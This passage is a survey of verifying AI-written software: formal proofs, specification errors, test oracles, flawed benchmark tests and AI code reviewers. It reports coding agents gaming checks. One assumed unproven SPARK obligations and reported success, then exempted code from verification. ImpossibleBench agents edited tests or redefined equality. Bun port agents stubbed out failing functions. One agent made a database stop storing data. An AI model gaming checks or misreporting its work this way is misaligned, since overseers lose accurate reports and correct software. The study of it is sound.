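*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes agent-written software that still had real defects after every proof succeeded. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, had coding agents write encryption algorithms, network protocols and a secure chat client in SPARK. The agents ran first on GPT-5.5 and then on Claude Opus 4.8. Philipp directed them and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs. The software has 77,700 lines, and SPARK's verifier proved all 49,280 proof obligations, about a tenth of which concern a data structure that a person had written.

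Most of the theorems are modest. For the hash functions, the AES cipher and the X25519 key exchange, the verifier proved that the code computes the specified function. For the network protocols and all the algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, it proved only that the code has no run-time errors, such as overflow or reading outside an array.

Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less time than comparable verification by hand. The estimate is based on one algorithm, FrodoKEM, which two parties use to agree on a secret key. A junior developer needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, for a similar implementation and proof, while Philipp supervised the agents for about six hours. The ratio is therefore about 40, or about 20 if review and preparing the agents' instructions are included. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative only. It involves a single junior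 developer, and both versions have proofs only about run-time errors, so it is little help in estimating how long it would take to prove that an algorithm is correct.

The agents' FrodoKEM code also had a bug. It packed two bits of the message into each coefficient, which is right for the algorithm's smallest parameter set but wrong for the larger ones. All the proofs succeeded, and the code passed the official tests for the smallest set. Only the tests for the larger sets exposed the mistake.

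Another bug was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The standard derives each key by hashing four values in a fixed order:

hash(K, H, X, session identifier).

Here K is the shared secret, H is a hash of the earlier exchange, and X identifies the key. The agent put X before H. No theorem covered the order, so every proof succeeded. The initial handshake also worked, because it depends only on H. The first encrypted packet then failed in a test against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. A test between two copies of the agent's program would probably have passed, since both would have derived the same wrong keys.

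Code can also compute the right result and still leak a secret through the time it takes, for instance by doing extra work whenever a bit of the key is 1. Philipp's functional proofs did not cover timing, so the agents had to keep revising some of the code until it passed two timing tests. A proof can cover timing if the specification does. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library written entirely by language models, has Lean proofs that its assembly code runs in constant time, meaning that secret data does not affect how long it takes. Such a proof relies on a model of the processor, which must correctly specify which instructions take a variable amount of time.

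Sometimes a proof leaves out a property that users would consider the main reason to use the software. Bertie, from the verified-cryptography company Cryspen, implements TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. Researchers have formally verified parts of its handshake. But the security firm Symbolic Software found that Bertie's client never checks whether a recognised authority issued a website's certificate or whether the certificate belongs to that website (*Cryspen's Approach to TLS*, 2026). An attacker could therefore impersonate any site using a certificate they made themselves, and the client would set up a properly encrypted connection to the attacker.

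### Faults in the trusted base

The memory error that Claude found beneath lean-zip, the verified compression library, came from one addition. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) explains that Lean stores each array of n bytes with a 24-byte header, so its runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. The runtime calculates this sum with 64-bit numbers, which wrap around to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the result is 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program read a practically unlimited amount of data into them and overwrite whatever is stored next.

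A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger the error by declaring that enormous size. The bug affected every version of Lean released by then, and any compiled Lean program that lets an attacker choose the size of a read could be vulnerable, whatever its developers had proved. Lean-zip's archive reader passed on the declared size without comparing it with the file's actual size, and no theorem covered that reader.

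The same experiment is also good evidence for verification, because the code the proofs covered had no memory errors. The post compares this with a 2011 study of the CompCert compiler, which found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes.

An agent can also add to the trusted base. SPARK has a command that tells the verifier to take a statement as true without proof. While writing an early version of ML-KEM, another key-agreement algorithm, Philipp's agent failed to prove some obligations, assumed them with this command, and reported success. Philipp noticed this during review and prohibited it in the agent's instructions. The agent then started marking sections of code as exempt from verification. Philipp couldn't ban all such exemptions, because some code, such as the part that opens network connections, needs them. A script could at least list every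 assumption and exemption, so the reviewer has to judge only those.

### The dispute over Cryspen's libraries

People also leave assumptions unchecked. Such assumptions were central to a public dispute in 2026 over libcrux, Cryspen's cryptographic library, which Signal uses. In late 2025, libcrux had produced wrong results on some platforms, causing decryption failures in Signal. In February, Symbolic Software (2026) published further flaws in Cryspen's software and questioned what "high assurance cryptography" means in practice. In one related library, a 32-bit message counter could return to zero after about four billion messages, causing the encryption to reuse values that must be unique.

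Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied a week later. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* argues that verification removes whole classes of errors from the verified parts, so that reviewers can concentrate on the rest, and that it was never supposed to guarantee software without bugs. Two of the bugs were in unverified code, one in a platform-specific function that Bhargavan had written and the other in a wrapper. Bhargavan wrote of libcrux that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". The paper also describes an older library, HACL*, which has 135,000 lines of code generated from verified source and 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, developers twice found errors in its specifications, but bugs in the unverified C were more common.

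Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* reports three errors in libcrux's specifications and proofs for ML-KEM. The first is in a decompression formula that multiplies a number y by 3329, divides by 2ᵈ, and rounds to the nearest whole number. Rounding this way requires adding half the divisor, 2ᵈ⁻¹, before dividing. The specification instead added 1664, which is half of 3329 rounded down and belongs in the compression formula. For y = 0 and d = 1, this gave 832 instead of 0. The second error was a missing encryption step, and the third was a lemma stating that 12-bit numbers fit into one bit.

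In the first two cases, the program was right and the specification was wrong. A complete proof would have exposed this, because correct code can't meet a specification that requires a different result. But the build settings made the proof checker accept the relevant proofs without checking them, while Cryspen's documentation listed the modules as verified. Bhargavan had also written that all the code must be reverified with every change to the repository, which is hard to reconcile with those settings.

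*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), Symbolic Software's paper on the case, counts 13 flaws, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. Bhargavan was right that most of the bugs lay outside the verified code, and the specification and proof errors did not themselves make the running program wrong. Kobeissi was also right that Cryspen had claimed proofs that nobody had checked. This seems more serious, because users choose such a library for its proofs. The paper also finds the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography. It attributes the difference between the projects to how clearly they document what their proofs cover and whether they check the proofs automatically after each change.

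The two companies also disagree about how the flaws became public. Symbolic Software says it proposed four fixes, and that Cryspen closed the proposals, blocked its account, and then used the fixes without credit. It also says Cryspen called the disclosures irresponsible. A Cryspen advisory in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) does credit Kobeissi with first reporting two of the bugs. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides with Kobeissi, Bhargavan later told a reporter, "we did not do great with these advisories."

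### Checking the specification

The most direct way to check a specification is to run it. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of programming-competition problems, does this with a method called Post2Exe, which turns a postcondition into an ordinary function and applies it to outputs known to be right or wrong. One wrong output, 0 for the list [5, 3, 7], is enough to show that the MaxCorrect predicate is too weak. Decompressing 0 would have revealed the error in the ML-KEM specification.

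Agarwal and colleagues use the same approach with official competition tests and with "hacks", inputs that competitors designed to break one another's programs. The hacks exposed faulty specifications that had passed every official test. The models' success rate kept falling as the researchers added tests, so the best model's rate of 77.8% may still be too high. When the researchers asked a language model to judge the specifications instead, it missed 26% of the failures that running the specifications had caught.

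Testing a specification on examples can miss errors that the examples don't cover. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,716 generated Rust files for 762 tasks. Running the specifications on examples rejected 23.6% of those that the verifier had accepted. Only 63.2% of the rest were provably equivalent to a reference specification. One task is to return a shortest list from a collection. A generated specification fixed the length of the result but didn't require it to come from the collection, so for the lists [1, 2] and [3] it allowed [9]. A test detects this error only if it includes a wrong answer of the right length.

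Mutation testing changes the program or the theorem slightly and runs the prover again. If the verifier still accepts a maximum function after it is changed to return the first entry, the specification is too weak. If the prover can still prove the theorem about 3^x after 51 is changed to 52, the theorem's assumptions contradict each other. Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's *VeriBench* includes 227 pairs of vulnerable and safe programs that serve a similar purpose. In one pair, both programs copy data into a buffer, but only the safe one first checks that the data fits. A useful theorem states that whenever the copy succeeds, the data was no longer than the buffer, rather than merely restating what the safe program returns. The unsafe program violates this property.

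Each mutation requires another proof attempt, and a failed attempt may mean only that the prover stopped before finding a proof. Mutation also can't show which behavior is correct. Swapping the two fields in Philipp's SSH program would have shown that no theorem constrains their order, but somebody would still have had to read the standard to learn the right order.

A team can also have two authors formalise the same requirement independently and then try to prove that the results agree. Wang and colleagues do this with a generated precondition P and postcondition Q and their reference counterparts P₀ and Q₀. They ask the verifier to prove four implications:

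- P₀ ⇒ P: the generated specification covers every input that the reference covers.
- Q ⇒ Q₀: it promises at least as much about the output.
- P ⇒ P₀: it covers no additional inputs.
- Q₀ ⇒ Q: it promises nothing more.

A failure of either of the first two suggests that the generated specification is too weak. But in 84.1% of the accepted files that this comparison flagged, at least one of the last two failed, which suggests that the specification required more than the reference did. The program provably met those extra requirements. The model may have written details of its own solution into the specification, or the reference may be incomplete. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious references and judged 36 of them probably defective. When they restored a missing guarantee to one, 10 of the 11 generated specifications that had differed from it became equivalent to it.

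Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement because two authors, especially two copies of one model, can misread a sentence in the same way. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish machine-readable specifications so that developers don't each have to translate the text. That would help with cryptography and file formats, though an error in the official version would reach everyone who relied on it.

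Human review is still needed, because no tool can find out what people wanted without asking them. But reviewers also miss errors. The wrong decompression formula came from a leading specialist and stayed in a public repository for 18 months. Reviewers probably do better when they can also see examples of what a specification accepts and rejects. It is easier to see that zero should not decompress to 832 than to notice that 1664 is wrong in the middle of a formula.

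### Whether specification is now the bottleneck

Agarwal and colleagues, Philipp, and Tolmach and Klaus all argue that specification becomes the bottleneck as agents get better at proofs. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) instead concludes that proof is the bottleneck, citing GPT-5.5's results on the VeriContest benchmark. The model wrote correct code for 92.2% of the problems but, when given both the code and the specification, produced a valid proof for only 14%.

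Vempaty and colleagues ran a second pipeline on most of the same benchmark, and its results allow a comparison of both stages. Of 6,870 attempts, only 1,545 ended with a fully verified program. Of the 1,316 that also passed the tests, 535 had a specification that passed its checks. Far more attempts failed before reaching a complete proof than failed afterwards because of the specification. But an agent can detect a failed proof and try again, while a program verified against a faulty specification looks correct unless someone checks the specification.

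Proof is also the part that more computing power helps most directly. People have to read the specifications for Signal's code, but not the proofs that Chaudhuri and colleagues obtained for it. The claim about specification is therefore most convincing as a claim about human attention, but it doesn't apply equally to all software. "This program never crashes" needs little adaptation from one library to the next, which is partly why Anthropic could prove it for so many. A payroll program needs its own specification, and the people who know the payroll rules can rarely read a formal language.

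## Tests written by the agents that write the code

Most software has no formal specification, so developers rely on tests. When an agent writes the code, it usually writes the tests as well. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) reports that Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the team's code, and that tests now take little effort to request. A suite of a thousand tests used to be a sign that somebody had thought hard about what the program should do. Now an agent can produce one on demand, so the size of a suite is weak evidence of such thought.

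### Code and tests with the same misreading

Many programs have no reliable test oracle, a difficulty known as the oracle problem. Leth (2026), in *Testing code when you don't know the right answer*, describes a program that reads a food journal and lists the foods that might be causing the user's symptoms. Neither Leth nor the user knows the correct list. A common workaround is to save the program's current output and fail any later version whose output differs. This works for old code whose behaviour people already accept, but for a new program it "just takes today's guess and protects it". Leth instead decided which food caused the symptoms and how strongly, then invented journals to match, so the correct answer was known.

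An agent can make the same mistake by running its own code and copying the output into a test. An agent that instead works out the expected output from the requirement can still misread the requirement. Suppose a shop wants orders over €50 to ship free, and a customer uses a €15 voucher on a €60 order. The shop meant the amount paid, €45, so this customer should pay for shipping. The agent thinks the shop meant the total before the voucher, and writes both the code and a test that expects free shipping. The test passes, and more tests based on the same reading would pass too. If someone later corrects the code, the test will fail and make the correction look like a bug.

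Suppose, for illustration, that an agent's code is wrong for 10% of requirements and its tests miss 10% of wrong code. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, wrong code passes for 1% of requirements. Now suppose that half of the wrong code comes from misreadings that the agent repeats in its tests. All of that half passes, along with 10% of the other half, so wrong code passes for 5.5% of requirements. If the agent improves its tests until they miss only 1% of the other half, the total falls only to 5.05%.

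Having someone else read the requirements and write the tests helps much more. If that person repeats only one in five of the agent's misreadings, the total falls to 1.9%, even if the tests miss 10% of the remaining errors. Osmani reports a gain of this kind from Anthropic's internal testing, where a separate grader with a written rubric raised Claude's success rate at generating structured files by up to ten percentage points.

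### Why independent authors make the same mistakes

Engineers have tried to get independence through N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s. Separate teams write programs from one specification, and the system takes a majority vote among the programs' outputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that such programs fail independently. In their experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted.

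The programs failed on average about seven times in 10,000, and six never failed. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million test inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation the year before. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. Two programmers who work separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

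P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each program has a 10% chance of failing on any of them, and that no program fails on the rest. Each program then has an average failure rate of one in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million, but the true rate is 1% × 10% × 10%, or one in 10,000, even if nobody copied anyone else's work.

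The same reasoning applies to requirements if θ is the probability that an author misreads a particular requirement. Two copies of the same language model could be even more likely than two programmers to share a misreading. If the model always misreads one requirement in 1,000 and never misreads the others, a second copy will repeat every misreading.

In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to authors who use different methods. The covariance between the two methods' difficulty functions then replaces the variance. It can be negative if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, and the two methods can then fail together less often than independence predicts. Testing with a method that differs from the author's is therefore more useful than testing with another copy of the author.

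Using a model from another company may provide less of that difference than one would hope. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found in 2025 that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Both studies relied largely on multiple-choice questions, so their figures don't show how often two models would misread the same software requirement, but they are a good reason to measure how independent the models' errors are before relying on that independence.

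### Passing tests without doing the job

An agent that understands a requirement correctly may still write code that only satisfies the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, measures this by changing the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written description, for instance by altering one expected value. The instructions were to follow the description and report any conflict, so any agent that passed the tests had violated them.

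OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks in one version built from real software projects. Some agents edited the tests or added special cases for the tested inputs. Others redefined the equality operator so that a wrong result counted as equal to the expected one, or counted calls to a function so that it could return different results for the same input.

Hiding the tests from agents reduced their cheating rate to nearly zero. Making the test files read-only prevented agents from editing them, but they could still cheat in other ways. On a set of short exercises, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from over 85% to about 1%. In another version of the software tasks, an explicit option to stop and report the problem cut its rate from 54% to 9%. The tasks were deliberately contradictory, so these rates don't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

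Later cases show the same behaviour on real software. When Sumner's Claude agents were translating Bun into Rust, they were told to get every part to compile, which led them to replace functions that had errors with empty stubs. Sumner also noticed suspiciously long comments justifying workarounds, and told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. In another 2026 case, an agent sped up a database by making it stop storing data. A benchmark that only timed the writes would have counted this as an improvement. A test could catch it by writing a record, restarting the database and trying to read the record back.

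Security fixes are a harder case, because the test often checks for one particular attack. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not introduce errors into the program's behaviour. Both models had low success rates. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable paths, or added fragile checks that satisfied the tests but left the cause in place. We can infer little about routine fixes from six vulnerabilities chosen for their complexity, but the results show why blocking one known attack is a poor test of a repair.

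### Wrong patches that pass benchmark tests

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for coding agents, uses real bug reports from Python projects. The agent gets the code as it was before the fix, and the benchmark then runs tests from the project on the agent's patch, including those the developers added with their own fix. The developers wrote these added tests with one particular fix in mind, so an incorrect patch may well pass them.

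In 2025, You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu studied patches from three agents that a benchmark had counted as correct. They found that 7.8% of these patches failed other tests in the same projects, which the benchmark had not run. They also generated new tests to compare each patch with the developers' fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. A difference doesn't prove an error, since a bug report can allow several reasonable fixes, but they checked by hand and judged 28.6% of the differing patches to be certainly wrong. Counting incorrect patches of both kinds as correct had inflated the agents' scores by about six percentage points.

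Another 2025 audit, UTBoost, used a language model to write additional tests. It identified 36 tasks whose original tests were too weak, and the corrections affected 24.4% of the leaderboard entries for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 human-checked tasks. Simpler benchmarks also have weak tests. In 2023, EvalPlus expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, and some models' measured success rates fell by as much as 29%.

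Tests can also reject correct code. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its models often failed, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of about 59% of them. Some tests, for example, required details that the description never mentioned. An agent can pass such a test only by guessing, by having seen the original solution, or by fitting its code to the test. Flaws in the benchmark may therefore explain part of a low score, and a high score still includes some wrong patches.

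Human developers also merge wrong code that passes its tests. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues) examines six bugs from SWE-bench projects where the existing tests passed both before and after the fix. It also describes an error in Java's standard binary search, which found the midpoint of a range by adding its two ends and halving the sum. For arrays of more than about a billion entries, the sum could exceed the largest number the program could store. The error survived for nearly a decade because nobody tested arrays that large.

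### Stronger oracles

A better oracle checks outputs without relying on expected values that the agent wrote. Several methods do this, and each can miss errors that another would catch.

#### Property-based and metamorphic testing

In property-based testing, the author states a rule that every output must obey, and a program generates thousands of inputs to try to break it. Osmani's examples include a rule that decoding an encoded message returns the original and a rule that a bank balance never becomes negative. The program tries inputs that the author would not have thought of, but it cannot correct a wrong rule. An agent that misunderstands the shop's vouchers could therefore state its misunderstanding as a rule.

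*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to code that other people had written. The paper's agent inferred properties of functions in 100 popular Python packages. Anthropic explains that the agent drew on function names, comments and documentation. In NumPy, a library for numerical computing, it found that a function for drawing random numbers from a distribution with only positive values sometimes returned negative ones. On manual review, 56% of the agent's bug reports were valid, and 32% were valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. Of the 21 reports ranked most promising, 86% were valid.

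The invalid reports are less worrying than they look because the agent tested code it had not written, so a misunderstanding could show up as a false alarm that somebody could investigate. When one agent writes both the code and the properties, the same misunderstanding can affect both and let incorrect code pass.

Metamorphic testing compares outputs for related inputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output for any of them. For example, adding 1 to every entry in a list must add 1 to its maximum. A faulty function that starts its running maximum at 0 breaks this rule because it returns 0 for both [−5, −2] and [−4, −1]. Checking that shuffling the list leaves the result unchanged would not expose this bug, so the choice of relation matters.

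The method has worked particularly well on compilers. In 2014, Vu Le, Mehrdad Afshari and Zhendong Su ran C programs on a given input, then deleted parts of the code that the input had not reached. The changed program must still produce the same output for that input. Checking this exposed 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers.

#### Differential testing

Differential testing gives the same input to two programs and reports any difference. In *Finding Bugs*, matklad (2026) used it on a Rust library that searches text for patterns. An older version searched "zabb" for a pattern that matches either "b" alone or any character followed by "abb". It returned "b", although the whole text also matches and starts earlier. The test generated random patterns and texts and compared the library's results with those of an oracle known to be correct. It found a different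 bug first and then this one. matklad knew about this bug in advance and so calls the evidence very weak, though the other bug makes it somewhat stronger.

By 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues had used randomly generated programs to compare C compilers and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. This method depends on the programs being compared having different faults. An agent that writes a second implementation for comparison can easily repeat its own misreading of the task, as one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's model. An established program or a slow, obvious algorithm is a better choice for the comparison.

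#### Mutation testing

Mutation testing can expose weak tests as well as weak specifications. A tool makes a small change to the code, and if every test still passes, the tests may be missing a case. For the maximum function, a tool could change the starting value from the first entry to 0. A suite that contains only [3, 9, 4] would still pass, so it needs a list of negative numbers. Some changes don't affect what the program does, and a person or another tool has to filter these out.

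Christopher Foster, Mark Harman and colleagues described in 2025 how Meta combines mutation testing with language models. A model inserts faults that resemble past privacy problems and writes tests to catch them. Across 10,795 classes of Android code, the system produced 9,095 altered versions and 571 tests, and engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed. But mutation testing treats the current code as correct. In the shop example, tests based on the agent's misreading could detect every mutation and still require free shipping for the wrong customers.

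#### Fuzzing and the search for logic bugs

A fuzzer's usual oracle is the crash, which can be detected without knowledge of the requirement, so the fuzzer can run unsupervised for a very long time. After the port, Bun's team fuzzed every parser in the program, running them 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes.

Language models find a different selection of bugs than fuzzers do. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared two systems that Google uses on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Over six months, the language-model system BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25%. Groß thinks this figure is probably too low, and separate experiments put the overlap at roughly 60%. Even at 60%, a substantial share of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one method, so Groß recommends using both. The work on 123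 libraries showed that proofs can go further than either method.

A program with a logic bug, such as the shop's voucher error, breaks an implicit rule about how it should work, usually without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) tested four ways of using language models to find such bugs, both by trying to detect historical logic bugs and by searching for unknown vulnerabilities. The simplest methods worked best, which is encouraging for teams without specialist testing tools. This also suggests that much of the difficulty lies in recognising the implicit rule. Elaborate tooling around the model may do little to help with that, because a model that has misunderstood the rule will still overlook the bug.

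All these methods can produce more findings than people can handle. In *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, Keles (2026) describes filing over 500 bug reports in a month while developing a property-based testing tool. Keles personally checked as many as possible, but came to doubt that all of them mattered, since billions of people had apparently never run into the bugs.

#### Held-out tests

Tests that the agent never sees are the most direct defence against gaming, because it cannot write special cases for inputs it doesn't know. They help against a shared misreading only if someone with a different understanding wrote them. At the shop, an employee could write down ten orders and what each customer should pay for shipping. This requires no programming, and a single order with a voucher would have exposed the error. Developers also have to keep the agent from seeing the results, since it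 can gradually work out the hidden tests through repeated attempts.

### An existing test suite as the oracle for Bun

Porting an existing program suits agents unusually well, because the old program defines the expected behaviour and may already have thorough tests. Bun's tests are TypeScript programs that check its behaviour from outside, so they work whether Bun is written in Zig or Rust. They also existed before the port, so the agents' misunderstandings of the Zig code couldn't influence them.

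On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with 1,386,826 assertions, each of which checks one result. The first full run on the build servers left 972 test files failing, and two days later only 23 still failed. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted, and after confirming by hand that the tests were really running. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model that did the work, but the program and its tests are public.

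Developers chose the assertions, often after fixing a particular bug, and the agents kept working until all of them passed. The assertions are therefore not independent random samples of how people use Bun. If they were, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below about two in a million. Although all the assertions passed, the port introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed.

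Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Zig runs the code inside an assert statement. With the Rust counterpart that Claude used, the compiler leaves out both the statement and the code inside it when it builds the version that users receive. One of these statements added a file to a list that Bun uses to refresh a web page during development, so the refresh worked in the developers' debug build but failed for some users.

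In another case, the agent had left a placeholder value instead of a calculated size. This lowered the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The lower limit also exposed an error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. A test would have needed hundreds of thousands of file names to reveal the problem.

An old suite also cannot reveal bugs that its authors never knew about. The first Rust release fixes 128 bugs present in the last Zig version, including one that leaked about 3 MB of memory each time a program used Bun to bundle its code. A port that reproduced all 128 could have passed the same tests, and a differential test against the old version would have treated the faulty behaviour as correct.

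Sometimes a test fails because the new program is better. One test gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error, since the old parser would run out of memory for tracking the levels. The Rust parser needed less of that memory and could read the file, so the test failed. Somebody had to decide whether the old limit was a requirement or an accident, because the test suite didn't show which it was.

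## Agents that review code and monitor running software

Agents now review code and monitor running software. Bun's Rust version passed every test and still contained 19 regressions. Review might have caught some of them before the code was merged, and monitoring might have caught others soon after release.

### Detection, false alarms and precision

A reviewer's detection rate is the share of defective changes that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good changes that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged changes that are defective, so it depends on how common defects are as well as on the reviewer.

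Suppose that 2% of changes are defective, and that a reviewer catches 80% of those and flags 10% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 changes, it flags 16 of the 20 defective ones and 98 of the 980 good ones. Only 16 of its 114 flags are right, a precision of 14%. In general, with a share p of defective changes, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f,

precision = dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

Catching every defect would raise precision only to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1.6% would raise it to 50%. The review is still useful because only four of the 886 unflagged changes (0.45%) are defective, compared with 2% of all changes. But developers have to investigate 98 false alarms to get that benefit, and they may stop reading the flags.

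OpenAI trained its code reviewer to raise fewer false alarms, accepting a somewhat lower detection rate in exchange. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) weigh the expected savings from a correct comment against the effort of checking it and the harm from a false alarm. Suppose a missed bug wastes two hours, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. If 14% of comments are correct, each comment loses about two minutes on average, while at 50% it saves 45 minutes.

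Low precision can end a bug-reporting program. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed their bug bounty after AI-generated reports pushed the share of confirmed bugs below 5%, according to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026). A second filter can improve precision. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) found that combining language models with program analysis at Tencent removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms from conventional bug-finding tools, while keeping most of the real bugs. A filter that removed 94% of the 98 false alarms above and kept all 16 correct flags would raise precision from 14% to 73%.

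### Measured detection rates

To measure how well an AI reviewer detects defects, researchers need to know which changes are defective. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, used 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. Every patch passed the tests of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, but many failed a stronger set of tests. After rechecking each patch's label against written rules, they counted 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct.

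Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each patch at three effort settings. They could read the whole code base and run their own tests. Depending on the model and setting, they accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones. More effort helped. Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. At low effort, Opus sometimes skipped its reasoning step, and it approved all 18 patches it reviewed that way.

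About 83.3% of the Django patches that pass the benchmark's ordinary tests are correct. If Opus reviewed them at medium effort, for about nine cents each, 90.9% of those it accepted would be correct. Shen and Zhang conclude that no setting is a strong gate, which runs against their interest because they work for Trust My Bot, a company that uses this kind of review to decide what developers may submit. The labels may be too strict. A model compared the 55 patches labelled wrong with the original bug reports and classified 32 as failing a test of behaviour that the report did not require, so some of the accepted patches that were labelled wrong may have been reasonable.

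*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) reports far higher detection rates. Six models judged short Python and Java programs, explained any defect and proposed a fix. The models accepted only 0.8% of the buggy programs and rejected 5.9% of the correct ones. In one buggy program, a function for the greatest common divisor called itself with the same arguments forever. A few simple tests would expose such a bug, whereas the wrong Django patches had already passed a test suite. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which defects earlier checks had removed.

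*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) also studied short programs, but only ones that had passed the visible tests. In one reading, an OpenAI model caught 10.7% of the defective programs, which a Claude model had written. Eight independent readings flagged 30.0% of the defective programs at least once, but also 16.0% of the correct ones. Auditors from three model families all missed the same 57 of the 110 defective programs. Two models rated these 57 cases and agreed that in 44 of them, the written task did not settle what the program should do. A better reviewer would not solve that problem, because somebody has to complete the specification.

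The last column applies the precision formula to each result, assuming that 2% of the changes that reach the reviewer are defective.

| Reviewer | Defective programs | Detection | False alarms | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, medium effort (Shen and colleagues) | Passed the project's tests | 53% | 6% | 16% |
| Haiku 5.5, medium effort (Shen and colleagues) | Passed the project's tests | 36% | 20% | 4% |
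| Eight readings by one model (Dong) | Passed visible tests | 30% | 16% | 4% |
| Six models, with explanation and fix (Farrag) | Short programs with known bugs | 99% | 6% | 26% |

### Reviews on real projects

Nobody has a complete list of the defects in a real project, so researchers test review agents indirectly, for example on past changes that later needed a fix. The developers of Sashiko, which reviews patches to the Linux kernel, ran it on 1,000 such changes and report that it found 53.6% of the bugs, all of which human reviewers had missed. This test can't measure false positives, because every change in it was defective. The developers estimate from limited manual checks that the false positive rate is within 20%.

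Kernel maintainers disagree about how useful Sashiko's reviews are. In *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, bexelbie (2026) recounts that Andrew Morton wants to make Sashiko mandatory for memory-management patches and cites a hit rate of about 60%. Lorenzo Stoakes objects that this figure counts reviews rather than comments. If every review contained three comments, and 60% of reviews had exactly one correct comment while the rest had none, only 20% of the comments would be correct. Maintainers have to check each comment, so the rate per comment is a better measure of their work.

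Another measure is how often developers act on a comment. At OpenAI, developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 agent comments in 341 public Python projects. Project members marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's.

Resolution is an imperfect sign that a comment was correct, because developers can close a discussion without changing anything or leave one open after accepting the advice. In 470 discussions that remained open, developers had accepted the agent's advice in 114, said the code was intentional in 112, and said the comment was mistaken in 67. The best predictor of resolution was whether the comment included replacement code, so the resolution rate partly measures how easy a suggestion is to apply.

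Trębacz and colleagues found that when GPT-5 reviewed code, giving it access to the whole code base and letting it run code increased the number of serious bugs it caught and reduced false alarms. This may partly explain the poor results in *SWR-Bench* (2025), where some combinations of tool and model made more than seven false comments per pull request.

### Reviewers from the same model family

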